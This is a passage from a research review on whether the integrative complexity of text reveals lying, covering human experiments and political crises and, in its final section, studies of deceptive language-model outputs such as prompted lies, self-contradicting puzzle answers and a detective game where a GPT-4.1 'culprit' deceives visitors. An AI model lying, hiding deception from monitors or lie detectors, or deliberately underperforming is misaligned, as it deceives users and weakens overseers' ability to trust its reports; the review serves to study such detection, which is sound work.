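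The direct evidence consists of four studies in two papers. Conway co-wrote both papers, and his group also devised the two subtype scores. The mix of real and experimental lies is reassuring, but no one outside the group appears to have repeated the work, and coders agree less well on the subtypes than on the overall score. An independent team might find smaller shifts, or might draw a different line between a list of reasons and a set of distinct dimensions.

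### Lying, or just arguing the other side

A liar in a counterattitudinal experiment argues for a view they don't hold while pretending to hold it. Barristers and school debaters also argue for views they don't hold, but without the pretense. If their texts also lose dialectical complexity and gain elaborative complexity, the pattern comes from arguing an unfamiliar side and has little to do with deception.

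No published study appears to have compared the two subtypes in honest, deceptive and openly role-played arguments. The nearest evidence comes from an interview method that measures something else. In *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues interviewed 171 people about topics on which they had strong views, such as COVID vaccination, abortion and the record of Britain's last Conservative government. The researchers told 87 people to give their real opinion and 84 to pretend they held the opposite one. The interviewer asked each person for all the reasons behind the opinion they had given, then asked them to argue against it as devil's advocate.

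Two raters, who didn't know who was lying, scored the transcripts from 1 to 7 for eloquence, meaning how plausible, personal and clear an answer was. Truth tellers averaged 4.84 when they explained their real opinion and 3.45 when they openly argued against it. Liars averaged 4.22 for the opinion they were faking, so they were more eloquent than truth tellers who openly argued the other side.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had time to prepare for the interview. Liars would have spent it on their fake opinion, whereas the devil's advocate question came second and probably surprised most people. The figures also measure eloquence, which isn't the same as integrative complexity. Even so, they show that comparing only texts for and against a person's own view could be very misleading. Among the truth tellers, that comparison would show a large difference between two sets of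 answers that contain no lies.

Liars offered about as many arguments as truth tellers did, both for the opinion they professed and against it. This is some evidence against a rise in elaborative complexity, which one might expect to come with more arguments. It isn't strong evidence, because a coder may treat a long list of arguments as support for a single opinion and score it no higher than a short list.

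The difference in eloquence also depended on the interview. Half the participants first watched an actor argue eloquently for the opinion they were about to give. In that group, truth tellers were more eloquent than liars by 1.01 standard deviations when explaining the opinion. Without the video, the difference was 0.17 and not statistically significant. The example apparently helped truth tellers more because they had more thoughts of their own to express. If complexity behaves the same way, a measure of it may detect lies only after some kinds of questions.

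Afterwards, participants described how they had tried to be convincing. Six liars said they had pretended to be confused when asked to play devil's advocate, although that question invited them to give their real opinion. No truth teller reported pretending to be confused, but seven said they hadn't been able to answer the question well, so the six liars had in effect imitated an honest person's difficulty. According to *All mouth and trousers?*, which covers the same kind of interview with opinions about protesters, liars take such care because they don't assume people will believe them, whereas truth tellers often do, and because they think inconsistency looks like a sign of lying. This is good evidence that some liars simplify their answers on purpose, which the strategic model allows and the strain model doesn't require.

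### Opinions and facts

Lies about opinions are convenient for complexity research because opinions come with reasons, which coders can score. But many lies that matter are about events, and coders don't score plain description. An excuse for filing a report late might contain enough evaluation to score, but much of the text around the lie would still be narrative.

Such lies also tend to contain a lot of truth. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had roughly a thousand people write a true account of an event in their lives and a version altered to gain an advantage. People who had received a speeding fine, for example, had to pretend that someone else had been driving. Participants then marked the false parts. About two thirds of a typical deceptive account was true, and much of the false third came from the writer's past experience. The language of the two versions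 barely differed. A language model trained on the accounts told them apart 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A complexity score for a whole passage would have the same difficulty. If one sentence in three is false and the rest accurately describe a real car journey, most of the scored text is unrelated to the lie.

Liars also plan differently depending on whether they are lying about their actions or their opinions. According to Leal and colleagues, people who lie about what they did usually plan to keep the story simple, while truth tellers plan to tell everything. In their own study of opinions, liars and truth tellers had much the same plans, mostly to rely on facts they knew and watch their demeanour. A result about opinions therefore can't be applied to a false alibi, where a liar has good reason to say less. The strategic model would also predict a different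 pattern for alibis.

### What other verbal cues show

Researchers have looked for signs of lying in language for decades, mostly with measures much cruder than integrative complexity. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 158 possible cues, Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that many had little or no connection with lying. In 2015, Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 44 studies of computer-measured cues and found, according to the summary in *Truth or lie* (Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023), that liars told shorter stories, with fewer different words and fewer exclusive words such as "but" and "except". Writers use exclusive words to draw contrasts, so using fewer of them fits a fall in dialectical complexity. Both models predict that half of Conway and colleagues' result, so this evidence doesn't help to choose between them.

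The findings are less consistent outside English. In a Dutch study, lies contained fewer exclusive words but otherwise resembled true statements. In a Spanish study, exclusive words did not distinguish lies from true statements, but prepositions and words about positive feelings and achievement were characteristic of true statements.

Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues ran a study with 400 Polish speakers. They asked each person about a dozen or so divisive subjects, including abortion, immigration and whether Robert Lewandowski is the best Polish footballer, and picked the two on which that person's views were most extreme. Each person spoke both for and against their own view on one subject, and did the same in writing on the other. The researchers told everyone to be as persuasive as possible, because other people would try to guess their real views.

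The lies were about 17 per cent shorter than the honest statements and scored about 6 per cent lower on the Gunning Fog index, a readability formula based on sentence length and long words. Two measures of sentence structure showed no difference. Programs that combined all the measures could identify lies at most 60 per cent of the time.

Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues attribute the simpler vocabulary to cognitive strain. But they attribute the difference in length to people having settled opinions on these subjects, and so having more arguments and facts ready for their real view. That could explain the vocabulary too, since people who have discussed a subject for years pick up its long words. The difference between lies and truth also didn't depend on whether people were speaking or writing, although strain should make it larger in speech, because a writer can stop, think and revise. *Are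 Intelligent People Better Liars?*, however, reports that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, told more believable lies in speech but not in writing, perhaps because they spent more time preparing and polishing what they wrote. If strain mostly affects speech, it may have little to do with the complexity of written lies.

Even the effect on length isn't consistent. *On lying and being lied to*, a study of 242 text conversations, found that liars wrote more words than truth tellers. Their partners didn't know anyone was lying but asked more questions during deceptive conversations, and answering those questions may account for some of the extra words. Motivated liars also avoided causal terms, such as "because" and "therefore". Writers often use these terms to connect points in favour of one view, so this finding counts against a general rise in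 elaborative complexity, though writers can connect points without them.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the theory that lying is more demanding than telling the truth. Neequaye, in *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, examines seven justifications for this theory, such as the need to suppress the truth. He concludes that it is unclear how well any of them holds up, which makes the theory hard to test. Lying may well take less effort when the lie is familiar and the truth is awkward to tell.

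### A test across datasets and languages

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, checked whether verbal cues to lying hold up across datasets. They count a text as deceptive if the writer argues for a claim they don't believe, even if the claim is true. For their first collection, German speakers wrote in favour of a claim, for example that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and then reported whether they believed it.

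The researchers worried that writing an argument might change the writer's mind, in which case some lies would be labelled as honest. For two later collections, one German and one English, they asked participants to choose which of ten claims they believed most strongly and explain why. Each participant then wrote one text arguing for that claim and one arguing for its opposite. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing texts and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

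The three collections contain 2,803 texts. None of the usual cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of them. Each collection has at least 800 texts, so even a correlation of .15, equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, would have remained significant after a strict correction for testing many cues. Any effect of lying on these cues was therefore probably small. Programs trained to spot the lies did little better than chance.

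Velutharambath and colleagues found significant cues in four older English datasets, but the cues were weak and sometimes reversed from one dataset to another. Higher scores for authentic-sounding language were associated with honesty when people argued about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, but with deception when they described their plans for the coming week. In three of the four datasets, liars used a more varied vocabulary than truth tellers, the opposite of what the strain model predicts. Classifiers worked well on one of the opinion datasets, but the researchers suspect the classifiers had learned quirks of that dataset instead of general signs of lying.

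The datasets may also differ because people care more about abortion than about watermelon seeds, even when they choose their favourite claim out of ten. Lying against a deep conviction may leave traces that lying about a weakly held belief doesn't. Conway and colleagues' result could then hold for strong attitudes but not for weak ones.

The cues in the 2025 study didn't include integrative complexity, so its results don't directly contradict Conway and colleagues. But the cues did include contrast words such as "but" and "except", which should become rarer if dialectical complexity falls sharply.

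The lack of a difference is hard to explain with the strain model, since lying should take effort whatever the writer is trying to do. The strategic model fits better, because everyone in the study wanted to be convincing, so the honest writers had the same reason as the liars to leave out concessions and build up one side. If so, the pattern Conway and colleagues found may reflect persuasion more than lying, and it would appear only when the liars are trying to persuade and the truth tellers aren't.

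The public English collection would allow a direct test. It contains 402 pairs of texts, and in each pair one person argues both sides of a topic under the same instruction to be convincing. The texts average just under 90 words, a reasonable length for a passage. At two minutes per text, a trained coder could score all 804 for dialectical and elaborative complexity in about 27 hours.

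## What happens to complexity when people argue for a side

People with strong convictions show the same shifts in complexity as the liars in the previous section. In Studies 1a, 1b and 2 of *Two ways to be complex and why they matter*, stronger attitudes went with lower dialectical complexity and higher elaborative complexity. The researchers examined several signs of a strong attitude, including how much a topic matters to someone, how extreme their position is and how readily the topic comes to mind.

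The result for strong attitudes isn't surprising. Someone who has cared about an issue for years has had time to collect reasons and work out how they fit together, and has usually stopped finding the other side's reasons persuasive. Here is an invented passage by a sincere campaigner for the city-centre driving fee:

> The fee can't come soon enough. It would get cars off the streets around the schools. It would also pay for the night buses the city has been promising us since I moved here.

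The passage would probably score 3 overall, with 1 for dialectical and 3 for elaborative complexity. The secret opponent in the previous section who pretended to support the fee would probably get the same scores.

A central problem for a lie detector is that a person who argues for a view they reject has to imitate someone who holds it, and a good imitation will share the features of sincere belief. A detector that treated low dialectical and high elaborative complexity as signs of lying would flag the most committed people first, and it would miss a liar who pretended to be torn between two views.

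Comparing a text with the same person's earlier writing would help a little. If the campaigner has always written about the fee like this, nothing has changed that needs explaining. But the earlier writing would have to be about the same topic, because people care much more about some topics than others. Even then, the detector could mistake someone who had recently become convinced for a liar.

Lying and conviction could still affect complexity by different amounts. Liars might, for instance, exaggerate the conviction they are imitating and concede even less than true believers do. To test this, researchers could ask committed supporters, lukewarm supporters and secret opponents of a policy to argue for it under the same instructions. Comparing only the opponents' honest and dishonest passages wouldn't be enough, because the opponents may be faking a stronger conviction than the one they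 actually hold.

### Explaining yourself to a stranger

Complexity also depends on whom people expect to answer to and whether they have already taken a position. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their thoughts on affirmative action quotas, University of California tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Some participants expected no one to ask about their views. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about their partner's views, while the rest heard that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

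The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts first and then rated each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise". The other half rated the policies first, so they had committed themselves to a position before they wrote. These are the average complexity scores of what they wrote:

| Expected conversation partner | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
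|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who hadn't yet taken a position, those who expected to talk with someone whose views they didn't know wrote the most complex thoughts. They averaged about half a point higher than people who expected no conversation, a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations judging by the reported test statistics. Tetlock and colleagues call this pre-emptive self-criticism, in which people who don't know which objections they will face try to anticipate several.

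When people knew their partner's views, they could take the easier route of shifting their own views towards them. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers more liberal, attitudes averaged about 5.5 among those expecting a liberal, 4.4 among those expecting a conservative and 4.8 among those expecting nobody. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards their audience and snap back once it has gone. Someone who does this deliberately is being slightly dishonest. Yet the thoughts written by the groups that shifted were, if anything, a little more complex than those of people who expected no conversation. Many of the shifts may have been sincere, so this doesn't show that insincere conformity has no effect on complexity. The shifts appeared only when people had written out their thoughts first, and the researchers suspect that participants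 had tried to see the issues from their partner's side.

The right-hand column is relevant to motivated reasoning because these participants had already given their conclusions, and most then expected to defend them. Their complexity averaged 1.64 with no audience and 1.39 with an audience of unknown views, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. It was slightly lower still with a liberal audience. The drop was smaller with a conservative audience and only borderline significant. Taking a position was not enough to simplify people's thoughts, since with no audience, those who had rated the policies first scored about the same as those who hadn't.

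The participants in this experiment didn't have to lie. They gave their own opinions and then thought of reasons why they were right, which the researchers call defensive bolstering. So a fall in complexity can show that someone is justifying a conclusion instead of looking for one, but it can't show that they disbelieve it. It could help detect motivated reasoning, but using it to detect lies would produce false alarms in cases like this.

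The change was small in absolute terms. Each person wrote about four issues, so a drop of 0.25 equals losing one point on one of them. The scores also predate the distinction between dialectical and elaborative complexity. People who had already taken a position listed more thoughts on the liberal side, which most participants favoured (2.16 per issue compared with 1.72). That looks like elaboration, but it also happened without an audience.

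A later experiment casts doubt on the first half of these findings. In *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity*, Ploger (2018) asked 185 undergraduates for their views on abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Some expected to explain themselves to a person whose views they didn't know, and the others expected to remain completely anonymous. Neither the overall score nor the ratio of dialectical to elaborative complexity differed significantly between the groups. The sample was probably large enough to detect an effect half as large as the one from 1989. But more people dropped out when they expected to explain themselves, so the results may leave out those who felt the most pressure. Ploger did not test what happens when people defend a position they have already taken, so the finding on motivated reasoning still rests mainly on the older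 experiment.

It is also unclear how a known audience affects complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues describe another experiment in which students wrote more complexly for an audience that agreed with them than for one that disagreed, perhaps because the prospect of disagreement was stressful. In the 1989 experiment, the mostly liberal participants scored slightly higher when they expected a conservative audience.

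### Thought or presentation?

Most research on integrative complexity assumes that people who write simply are thinking simply. The rival view is that people adjust the complexity of what they write to manage impressions. A leader might make a simple statement to show an opponent that he won't back down, or a complex one to appear reasonable while intending no compromise. The complex statement would be more deceptive than the simple one but would get a higher score.

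Suedfeld and colleagues point out that it doesn't always matter whether complexity reveals how people think or people choose it for effect. If a government's statements become simpler before it goes to war, the change is a useful warning either way. The distinction matters much more for detecting lies. Liars may find it hard to hide a change in complexity if it reveals how they think, but if they can choose it for effect, they can choose whatever level an honest person would be likely to show.

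Comparing private documents with public ones is one way to test the two views. Suppose a government is heading for war. If stress has simplified its leaders' thinking, their private letters and minutes should become simpler along with their speeches. If they are only trying to look firm, only the speeches should become simpler. Researchers found a difference between private and public documents in two studies and none in three others.

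That count slightly favours the view that complexity reflects thought, but five studies of different leaders are weak evidence. Speechwriters draft many public statements, so a difference could reflect a change of author, and a small study could easily miss a real difference. In one of the two studies that found a difference, the private documents were simpler. Stewart (2009) reports in *Using Psychological Indicators to Predict Crisis Escalation* that Japanese leaders planning the attack on Pearl Harbor used less complex language among themselves than when they presented their plans to the Emperor for approval. They probably wanted to appear thorough rather than firm when they spoke to him.

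A defender of the impression management theory can also reply that private documents are not really private. Ministers in a closed meeting want to impress one another, and famous people may write their diaries with future biographers in mind. A language model's chain of thought raises a similar doubt, since developers and monitoring programs read it. But Suedfeld and colleagues observe that if people also want to impress themselves, even a thought becomes a kind of presentation, and no evidence could count against the theory.

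Complexity also falls in people who have little to gain from seeming simple. Students' complexity fell when experimenters exposed them to stressful noise and as an important exam approached. Researchers also found marked drops in the complexity of what novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association wrote during periods of acute social stress, even when they were writing about something else. It's hard to see what impression a novelist would be trying to make by leaving out a second point of view during a distant war. These results don't rule out impression management elsewhere, but they show that complexity can fall without it.

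Elections are harder to interpret. American presidents tend to speak more simply while campaigning than after they have won. They may believe that simple messages win votes and that governing calls for more careful ones. Campaigns are also exhausting, so complexity may rise again once candidates have rested. New presidents also get new information and advice, which could lead them to see more sides of an issue.

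Canadian elections follow a partly different pattern. As an election approached, but before it was called, the speech of governing party members became more complex and that of opposition members less so. Campaign speeches were much simpler than speeches in Parliament. The government and opposition faced the same election, so general pre-election stress doesn't easily explain why their complexity moved in opposite directions. A government defending its record and an opposition attacking it have different things to gain, which suggests impression management plays some part. Suedfeld and colleagues conclude that complexity reflects both how people think and how they try to influence others.

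### Before a surprise attack

A government preparing a surprise attack holds a strong conviction, is under great stress and is keeping a secret. Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, scored documents from nine twentieth-century international crises that ended in such an attack. The attackers' complexity was lower two to four weeks before the attack than three months before. The victims' complexity was higher one week before the attack than two to four weeks before, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack and immediately afterwards.

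The study's abstract gives the timing of these changes but not their size in scale points. According to Stewart, the attacker's complexity fell in eight of the nine cases; the exception was Argentina before the Falklands War. If rises and falls had been equally likely, eight or more falls would have occurred only about 2 per cent of the time.

If a government planning a surprise attack wants to seem peaceful, it should talk about compromise and the other side's legitimate concerns, which would raise its complexity score. Suedfeld and colleagues make this point about impression management in general, noting that complex statements would have been a better disguise. The attackers' scores fell instead, perhaps because they were bad at deception or because the strain of keeping a secret simplified their language. Neither explanation covers the victims, whose complexity fell to the same level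 once the attack had begun, when they had no attack of their own to hide.

Complexity also falls when leaders approach war openly, as Suedfeld and Tetlock found in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977). In crises like that of 1914, where tension builds on all sides, leaders in every country involved make simpler statements, whether or not they are hiding anything.

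The Cuban Missile Crisis is a small counterexample to the idea that keeping a secret lowers complexity. Within President Kennedy's inner circle, complexity rose as members weighed possible solutions, then fell as their options narrowed. It did not fall for Kennedy and his brother Robert, who alone knew of a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba. However, knowing that there was a way out may have relieved some of their stress.

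Stress could explain much of the change in complexity before the surprise attacks. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, describes a "cognitive manager" model in which people first respond to a difficult problem by gathering more information and thinking more complexly. If the problem goes on too long or becomes too severe, they run out of mental resources and look for a simple solution, such as attacking. Before the surprise attacks, the victims might have been in the first phase while the attackers were already in the second. The model fits the data well, but it can explain either a rise or a fall in complexity, so it makes a firm prediction only if researchers can tell in advance when people will become exhausted.

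Resolve explains the timing at least as well. A government that has decided to attack no longer needs to weigh its options, but its victim still does until the attack begins. After that, the victim has little to decide except how to fight back. Terrorist groups show a similar pattern. The University of Maryland's *Predicting Terrorist Attacks by Automating Integrative Complexity* (2017) reports a study in which both kinds of complexity in terrorists' public rhetoric increased until two months before an attack. In the last month, dialectical complexity dropped while elaborative complexity rose. Lying produced the same combination in the experiments, but so did strong attitudes, and few people doubt that terrorists mean what they write about their enemies.

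Leaders may also simplify their language to show resolve. Morrison (2023) argues that adversaries see less complex leaders as more resolute and therefore challenge them less. But showing resolve only makes sense if the leader wants the other side to notice it, and a leader about to launch a surprise attack probably would not.

Neither stress nor resolve easily explains the evidence on Japan. The University of Maryland paper lists Pearl Harbor among the attacks that followed a drop in leaders' complexity, but the internal planning documents that Stewart discusses showed no clear drop just before the attack. If both findings are right, the planners' public language changed while their private language didn't, as one would expect from impression management. But the two studies may have covered different people and dates, and the planners' private language may already have been simple.

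On balance, resolve, probably combined with stress, explains the surprise attacks better than concealment does. The nine cases also can't be used to estimate how often a fall in complexity would be a false alarm, because all of them ended in an attack. To use such a fall as a warning, an analyst would need to know how often governments show it and then don't attack. Leaders also differ. When Russia was deciding to seize Crimea, its defence minister's complexity dropped but Vladimir Putin's stayed the same.

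### Honest reasons for the same shifts

The complexity of honest people's reasoning changes with the question they are answering, and it tends to rise when the question brings two of their values into conflict. In one of Tetlock's experiments, moderate liberals who valued both equality and their own prosperity gave their most complex answers when he asked whether they would pay higher taxes to help the poor. Moderate conservatives who valued national defence and their own prosperity gave theirs when he asked about higher taxes for defence. Students also wrote more complex essays about economic growth and the environment, which they saw as conflicting, than about economic growth and preserving human life.

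Value conflict may also explain why people at the political extremes often score low. Tetlock (1984) scored confidential interviews with 89 British members of Parliament. Moderate socialists scored highest, and politicians at both ends of the spectrum scored lowest. In Tetlock's view, people near the moderate left care about both equality and individual freedom, so they often have to trade them off. Those who put one of these values well above the other have less to reconcile. Because the interviews were confidential, the politicians had less reason than usual to tailor their answers to voters.

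An honest answer can therefore score lower than a lie simply because its author finds the question easy. If researchers compared a model's honest answers about taxes and poverty with its lies about another subject, they might measure only the difference between the subjects. Even on one subject, the side someone takes can also affect the score. Israeli prime ministers used more complex arguments when they asked their parliament to support conciliation with Arab states than when they argued for a tougher line, perhaps because conciliation was harder to win support for.

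People's roles also affect how complexly they express themselves. In a dispute over logging in an old-growth forest in British Columbia, the provincial government and its scientific panel wrote more complexly than either the environmental activists or the timber companies. The government had to satisfy both sides, while the activists and companies only had to argue for their own. When Canada had a minority government, members of both the governing and the opposition party showed more complexity, presumably because they needed each other's votes.

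Politicians' statements also tend to become more complex when they move from opposition into power, and politicians who don't make this shift are more likely to lose their position. A revolutionary may be equally sincere when denouncing a government and when running one a year later. A language model that learned from human writing might show a similar difference between playing a critic and playing a minister, without lying in either role.

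Stress can affect even people who only write about a conflict. Newspaper editorials about relations between countries became less complex when those relations worsened, although the editorial writers took no part in the decisions. Stewart found that the complexity of columns by a close aide of President Robert Mugabe helped account for the level of government violence in Zimbabwe in 2007 and 2008. The aide may have known what was coming or been reacting to the same events as the government. Stewart could not test whether the model would predict violence in a later period.

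Different kinds of stress also affect complexity differently. Men's complexity rises during personal crises such as illness or the end of a marriage, then returns to its earlier level, while women's shows no such change. Complexity falls in both men and women as they approach death. People also tend to write more complex accounts of stressful events afterwards than during them, so two honest accounts of the same crisis by the same person may get quite different scores.

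## What lies and deliberate underperformance look like in model outputs

No published study appears to have scored honest and deceptive model outputs for integrative complexity, so predictions about how a model's lies would score have to come from research on people and studies of other features of model text.

### Strain, strategy and imitation

The strain model assumes that liars have limited attention. A language model doesn't get tired, and it does about as much computation per word for a lie as for an honest answer. A lie may still need more steps, because the model has to come up with a false answer that fits everything else it has said. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, found that three models wrote more reasoning before answering when instructed to lie than when instructed to tell the truth.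 But the extra work doesn't have to simplify the answer, because a model that reasons first can work out the lie beforehand and then write it with any number of perspectives. If strain affects the answer at all, both dialectical and elaborative complexity should fall, and they should fall further when the model has to answer immediately.

The strategic model assumes only that a writer has an aim and produces text that serves it, so its predictions for people should apply to language models too. These predictions are easier to test on language models, because an experimenter can write the aim into the instructions instead of guessing it.

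Models might also lie the way people do because they learned to write from people. A model that argues for a view it would otherwise reject could reproduce the pattern of less dialectical and more elaborative complexity that Conway and colleagues found, without any strain or plan. But lies in human writing are rarely labeled, and a good lie looks like an honest statement. Fiction writers do show readers who is lying, and their liars tend to dodge questions and trip over their words. A model that imitated these characters would probably give short, evasive answers that scored low on both subtypes.

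There is some evidence against the idea that models imitate the way human liars write. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite true statements so that a lie-detecting program would classify them as deceptive. People succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time and Llama 4.2 per cent. People seem to have used cues that actually accompany lying, whereas Llama made generic changes that the program counted as signs of truth. So this model apparently couldn't write like a human liar on request. However, it was rewriting other people's stories and might write differently when telling its own lies.

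| Account | Dialectical complexity | Elaborative complexity | What the shift should depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | falls | falls | whether the model can reason first |
| Strategy, to persuade | falls | rises | the aim |
| Strategy, to look fair-minded | rises | may not change | the aim |
| Imitation of people who argue against their own view | falls | rises | the kind of text |
| Imitation of fictional liars | falls | falls | the kind of scene |

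A model's lies could show the human pattern because the model is trying to persuade or because it is imitating human liars, so finding the pattern wouldn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could test this by keeping the question the same and changing the model's aim. If the model conceded more when told to deceive by seeming even-handed, it would be adapting its text to that aim and not just copying a typical liar.

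### How researchers establish that a model lied

A false statement isn't necessarily a lie. Language models often state falsehoods with no sign that they have the right answer, and researchers call this hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for confusing hallucination with intentional deception. This confusion would be a serious problem for a complexity study, because a hallucinated answer would probably be written just like an honest one.

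The simplest remedy is to check that a model answers a question correctly and then tell it to lie. If it gives a wrong answer only when told to lie, ignorance can't explain the error. This method can produce thousands of honest and deceptive answers to the same questions. But a model that lies on request is a bit like an actor playing a swindler, because it is following an instruction and the person who gave the instruction isn't fooled.

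Other researchers give the model a reason to deceive and leave the choice to it. The MASK test puts models under pressure to say something false. Another test, DeceptionBench, compares a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt that encourages deception, and treats the neutral answer as honest. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* that a model might also deceive when nobody has given it a reason to, and they tried to detect this with logic puzzles.

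Each puzzle lists who can contact whom. Suppose Ann can contact Ben, Ben can contact Carla, and Dev can contact Eli. People can pass messages along, but only in the direction stated. If the puzzle asks whether Ann can contact Eli, the answer is no, because nobody links Carla to Dev. In other puzzles the chain is complete and the answer is yes. The researchers shuffled the facts, used chains of 3 to 80 people, and gave 16 models 1,000 puzzles of each type and length.

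They calculated two scores. The Deceptive Intention Score is the natural logarithm of a model's accuracy on complete chains divided by its accuracy on broken ones. A model that gets 90 per cent of complete chains right and 60 per cent of broken ones scores ln(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41. Equal accuracy gives 0. A positive score means the model tends to invent missing links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook real ones. Since some models may be biased towards answering "yes", the researchers also asked whether Ann *cannot* contact Eli, and averaged the two results.

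The Deceptive Behavior Score is the probability that the model gets the long question wrong but correctly answers a follow-up about a shorter stretch of the same broken chain, such as whether Ben can contact Dev. It is again averaged over the two wordings. If this happened on 25 of 100 broken chains with each wording, the score would be 0.25. The researchers reason that the model's answer to an easy question reveals what it believes, so a contradictory answer to the hard one suggests that it said something it believed was false.

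For most models, both scores rose as the chains got longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini began to contradict themselves when chains reached 20 people, and Microsoft's weaker phi-4 did so at 5. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone proves deception, but they consider high scores on both strong evidence of it.

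An honest mistake could produce the same results. A broken chain of 80 people is missing only one link, so a model that loses track might reasonably assume the chain is complete, just as someone skimming a long contract might assume it contains the usual cancellation clause. The model would then do worse on broken chains than on complete ones, but still get the short question right because it is easier. Both scores would rise with length. The puzzles show that models contradict themselves in a consistent direction, but not that they are trying to make anyone believe something false.

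The puzzle answers also can't be scored for complexity, because the models answer only "Yes" or "No". Even a full explanation would only trace a path through a list of names, which is plain description. A complexity study would need a question that involves both a judgement and a fact the model demonstrably knows. For example, researchers could give a model a report that a child's car seat failed a crash test, confirm that it can state the result, and then have it advise parents on behalf of the manufacturer. If the model recommended the seat and claimed the seat had passed, its advice would contain a known falsehood and a coder could score it for complexity.

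### Shorter answers, more hedges and more questions

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), one of the closest studies of deceptive model text, used a detective game at an Italian science festival. Visitors questioned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about an incident such as an offensive email. One copy played the culprit and was allowed to deceive, while the other had to answer truthfully. Both were told to persuade the visitor to shut off the other copy, so the honest one also had a reason to be convincing. Visitors could ask each copy up to four questions, and they completed 415 games.

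The culprit's answers averaged 70.7 words, compared with 75.1 for the truthful copy. Of the culprit's answers, 29.8 per cent contained a hedge, such as the Italian for "perhaps" or "probably", compared with 16.6 per cent of the truthful copy's. The culprit also asked three times as many questions (0.36 per answer, against 0.12). Visitors barely used these differences and picked the culprit in only 56.6 per cent of games.

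These figures reflect the role of culprit more than lying itself. The culprit didn't have to lie, and some of its answers were presumably true, which would make the differences smaller than if lies were compared with truths. But some of the difference may come from the culprit having less to say. In the email case, the truthful copy could talk about routine checks, while the culprit had to invent an alibi or change the subject. The culprit's questions also fit the idea that models imitate fictional liars, since suspects in detective stories often answer one question with another.

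Candussio and colleagues didn't measure integrative complexity. Shorter answers would tend to lower it a little, because they leave less room for a second view, but a difference of four or five words is probably too small to matter. Hedges could raise it. A coder might give a 2 to "The security was good, I suppose", since the hedge qualifies a judgement. But "I was probably running my checks at nine" is a hedged description, which doesn't get a score. Asking the detective a question adds no perspective unless the question itself contains one. Here is an invented answer with all three features:

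> I was probably running my usual checks. Shouldn't you be asking who had the password?

A human coder would probably mark this answer unscorable. It is clearly evasive, but the scale doesn't measure evasiveness. In longer answers that contain judgements, the extra hedges might raise the score while the missing content lowered it, so the average could stay about the same.

### "Many residents" and "some experts"

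In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared texts that two smaller models wrote in response to neutral prompts and to prompts asking for misinformation. The texts covered elections, public services, health, finance and education, with 18 to 20 neutral texts and 27 to 34 requested misinformation texts for each model and topic. They counted vague phrases from a fixed list, such as "many residents", "local officials" and "in recent months". These phrases appeared between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph in the requested misinformation, depending on the topic, and never in the neutral texts. The requested misinformation also had shorter words in nearly every comparison.

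These texts may not have been false, so the difference between some and none may be less useful for detecting lies than it looks. The researchers had two people check 150 items from a separate, larger collection that models had also written as misinformation. They judged 114 items true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, and none verifiably false. That collection had passed through a filter that favoured credible texts, so the proportions may not apply to the first set. Still, asking a model for misinformation doesn't guarantee a lie. The vague phrases may instead reflect the kind of story the models associated with the prompt.

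Vague groups can raise a complexity score or leave it unchanged, depending on what they think. Take two invented sentences about the city-centre driving fee:

> Many residents are furious about the fee, and some experts warn that it will empty the centre.

> Some experts welcome the fee because it would clear the air, but many residents have good reason to fear for the local shops.

The first sentence would get a 1 because everyone in it is on the same side. The second would get a 3, entirely from dialectical complexity. A writer who wants to seem balanced can invent both the experts and the residents, and the coder has no reason to ask whether they exist. Using shorter words wouldn't affect a trained coder's score. Kanaan and colleagues didn't measure complexity either.

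*The Facade of Truth* (2026) found nearly the opposite of the short, vague text in the other two studies. It had models write evidence for false claims and then improve it over five rounds of review. The evidence got longer with revision, and it could also gain dates and references to trusted sources such as Reuters or *Nature*. Someone who had learned to distrust short or vague text might have found it reassuring. The effort put into a lie may affect its style more than the fact that it is a lie.

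### Balanced answers as a house style

Chatbots usually answer political questions by describing what supporters say, what critics say, and how the right choice depends on one's priorities. Developers often encourage this style on contested subjects. It could seriously distort a study of integrative complexity, because it affects the score whether or not the answer is honest.

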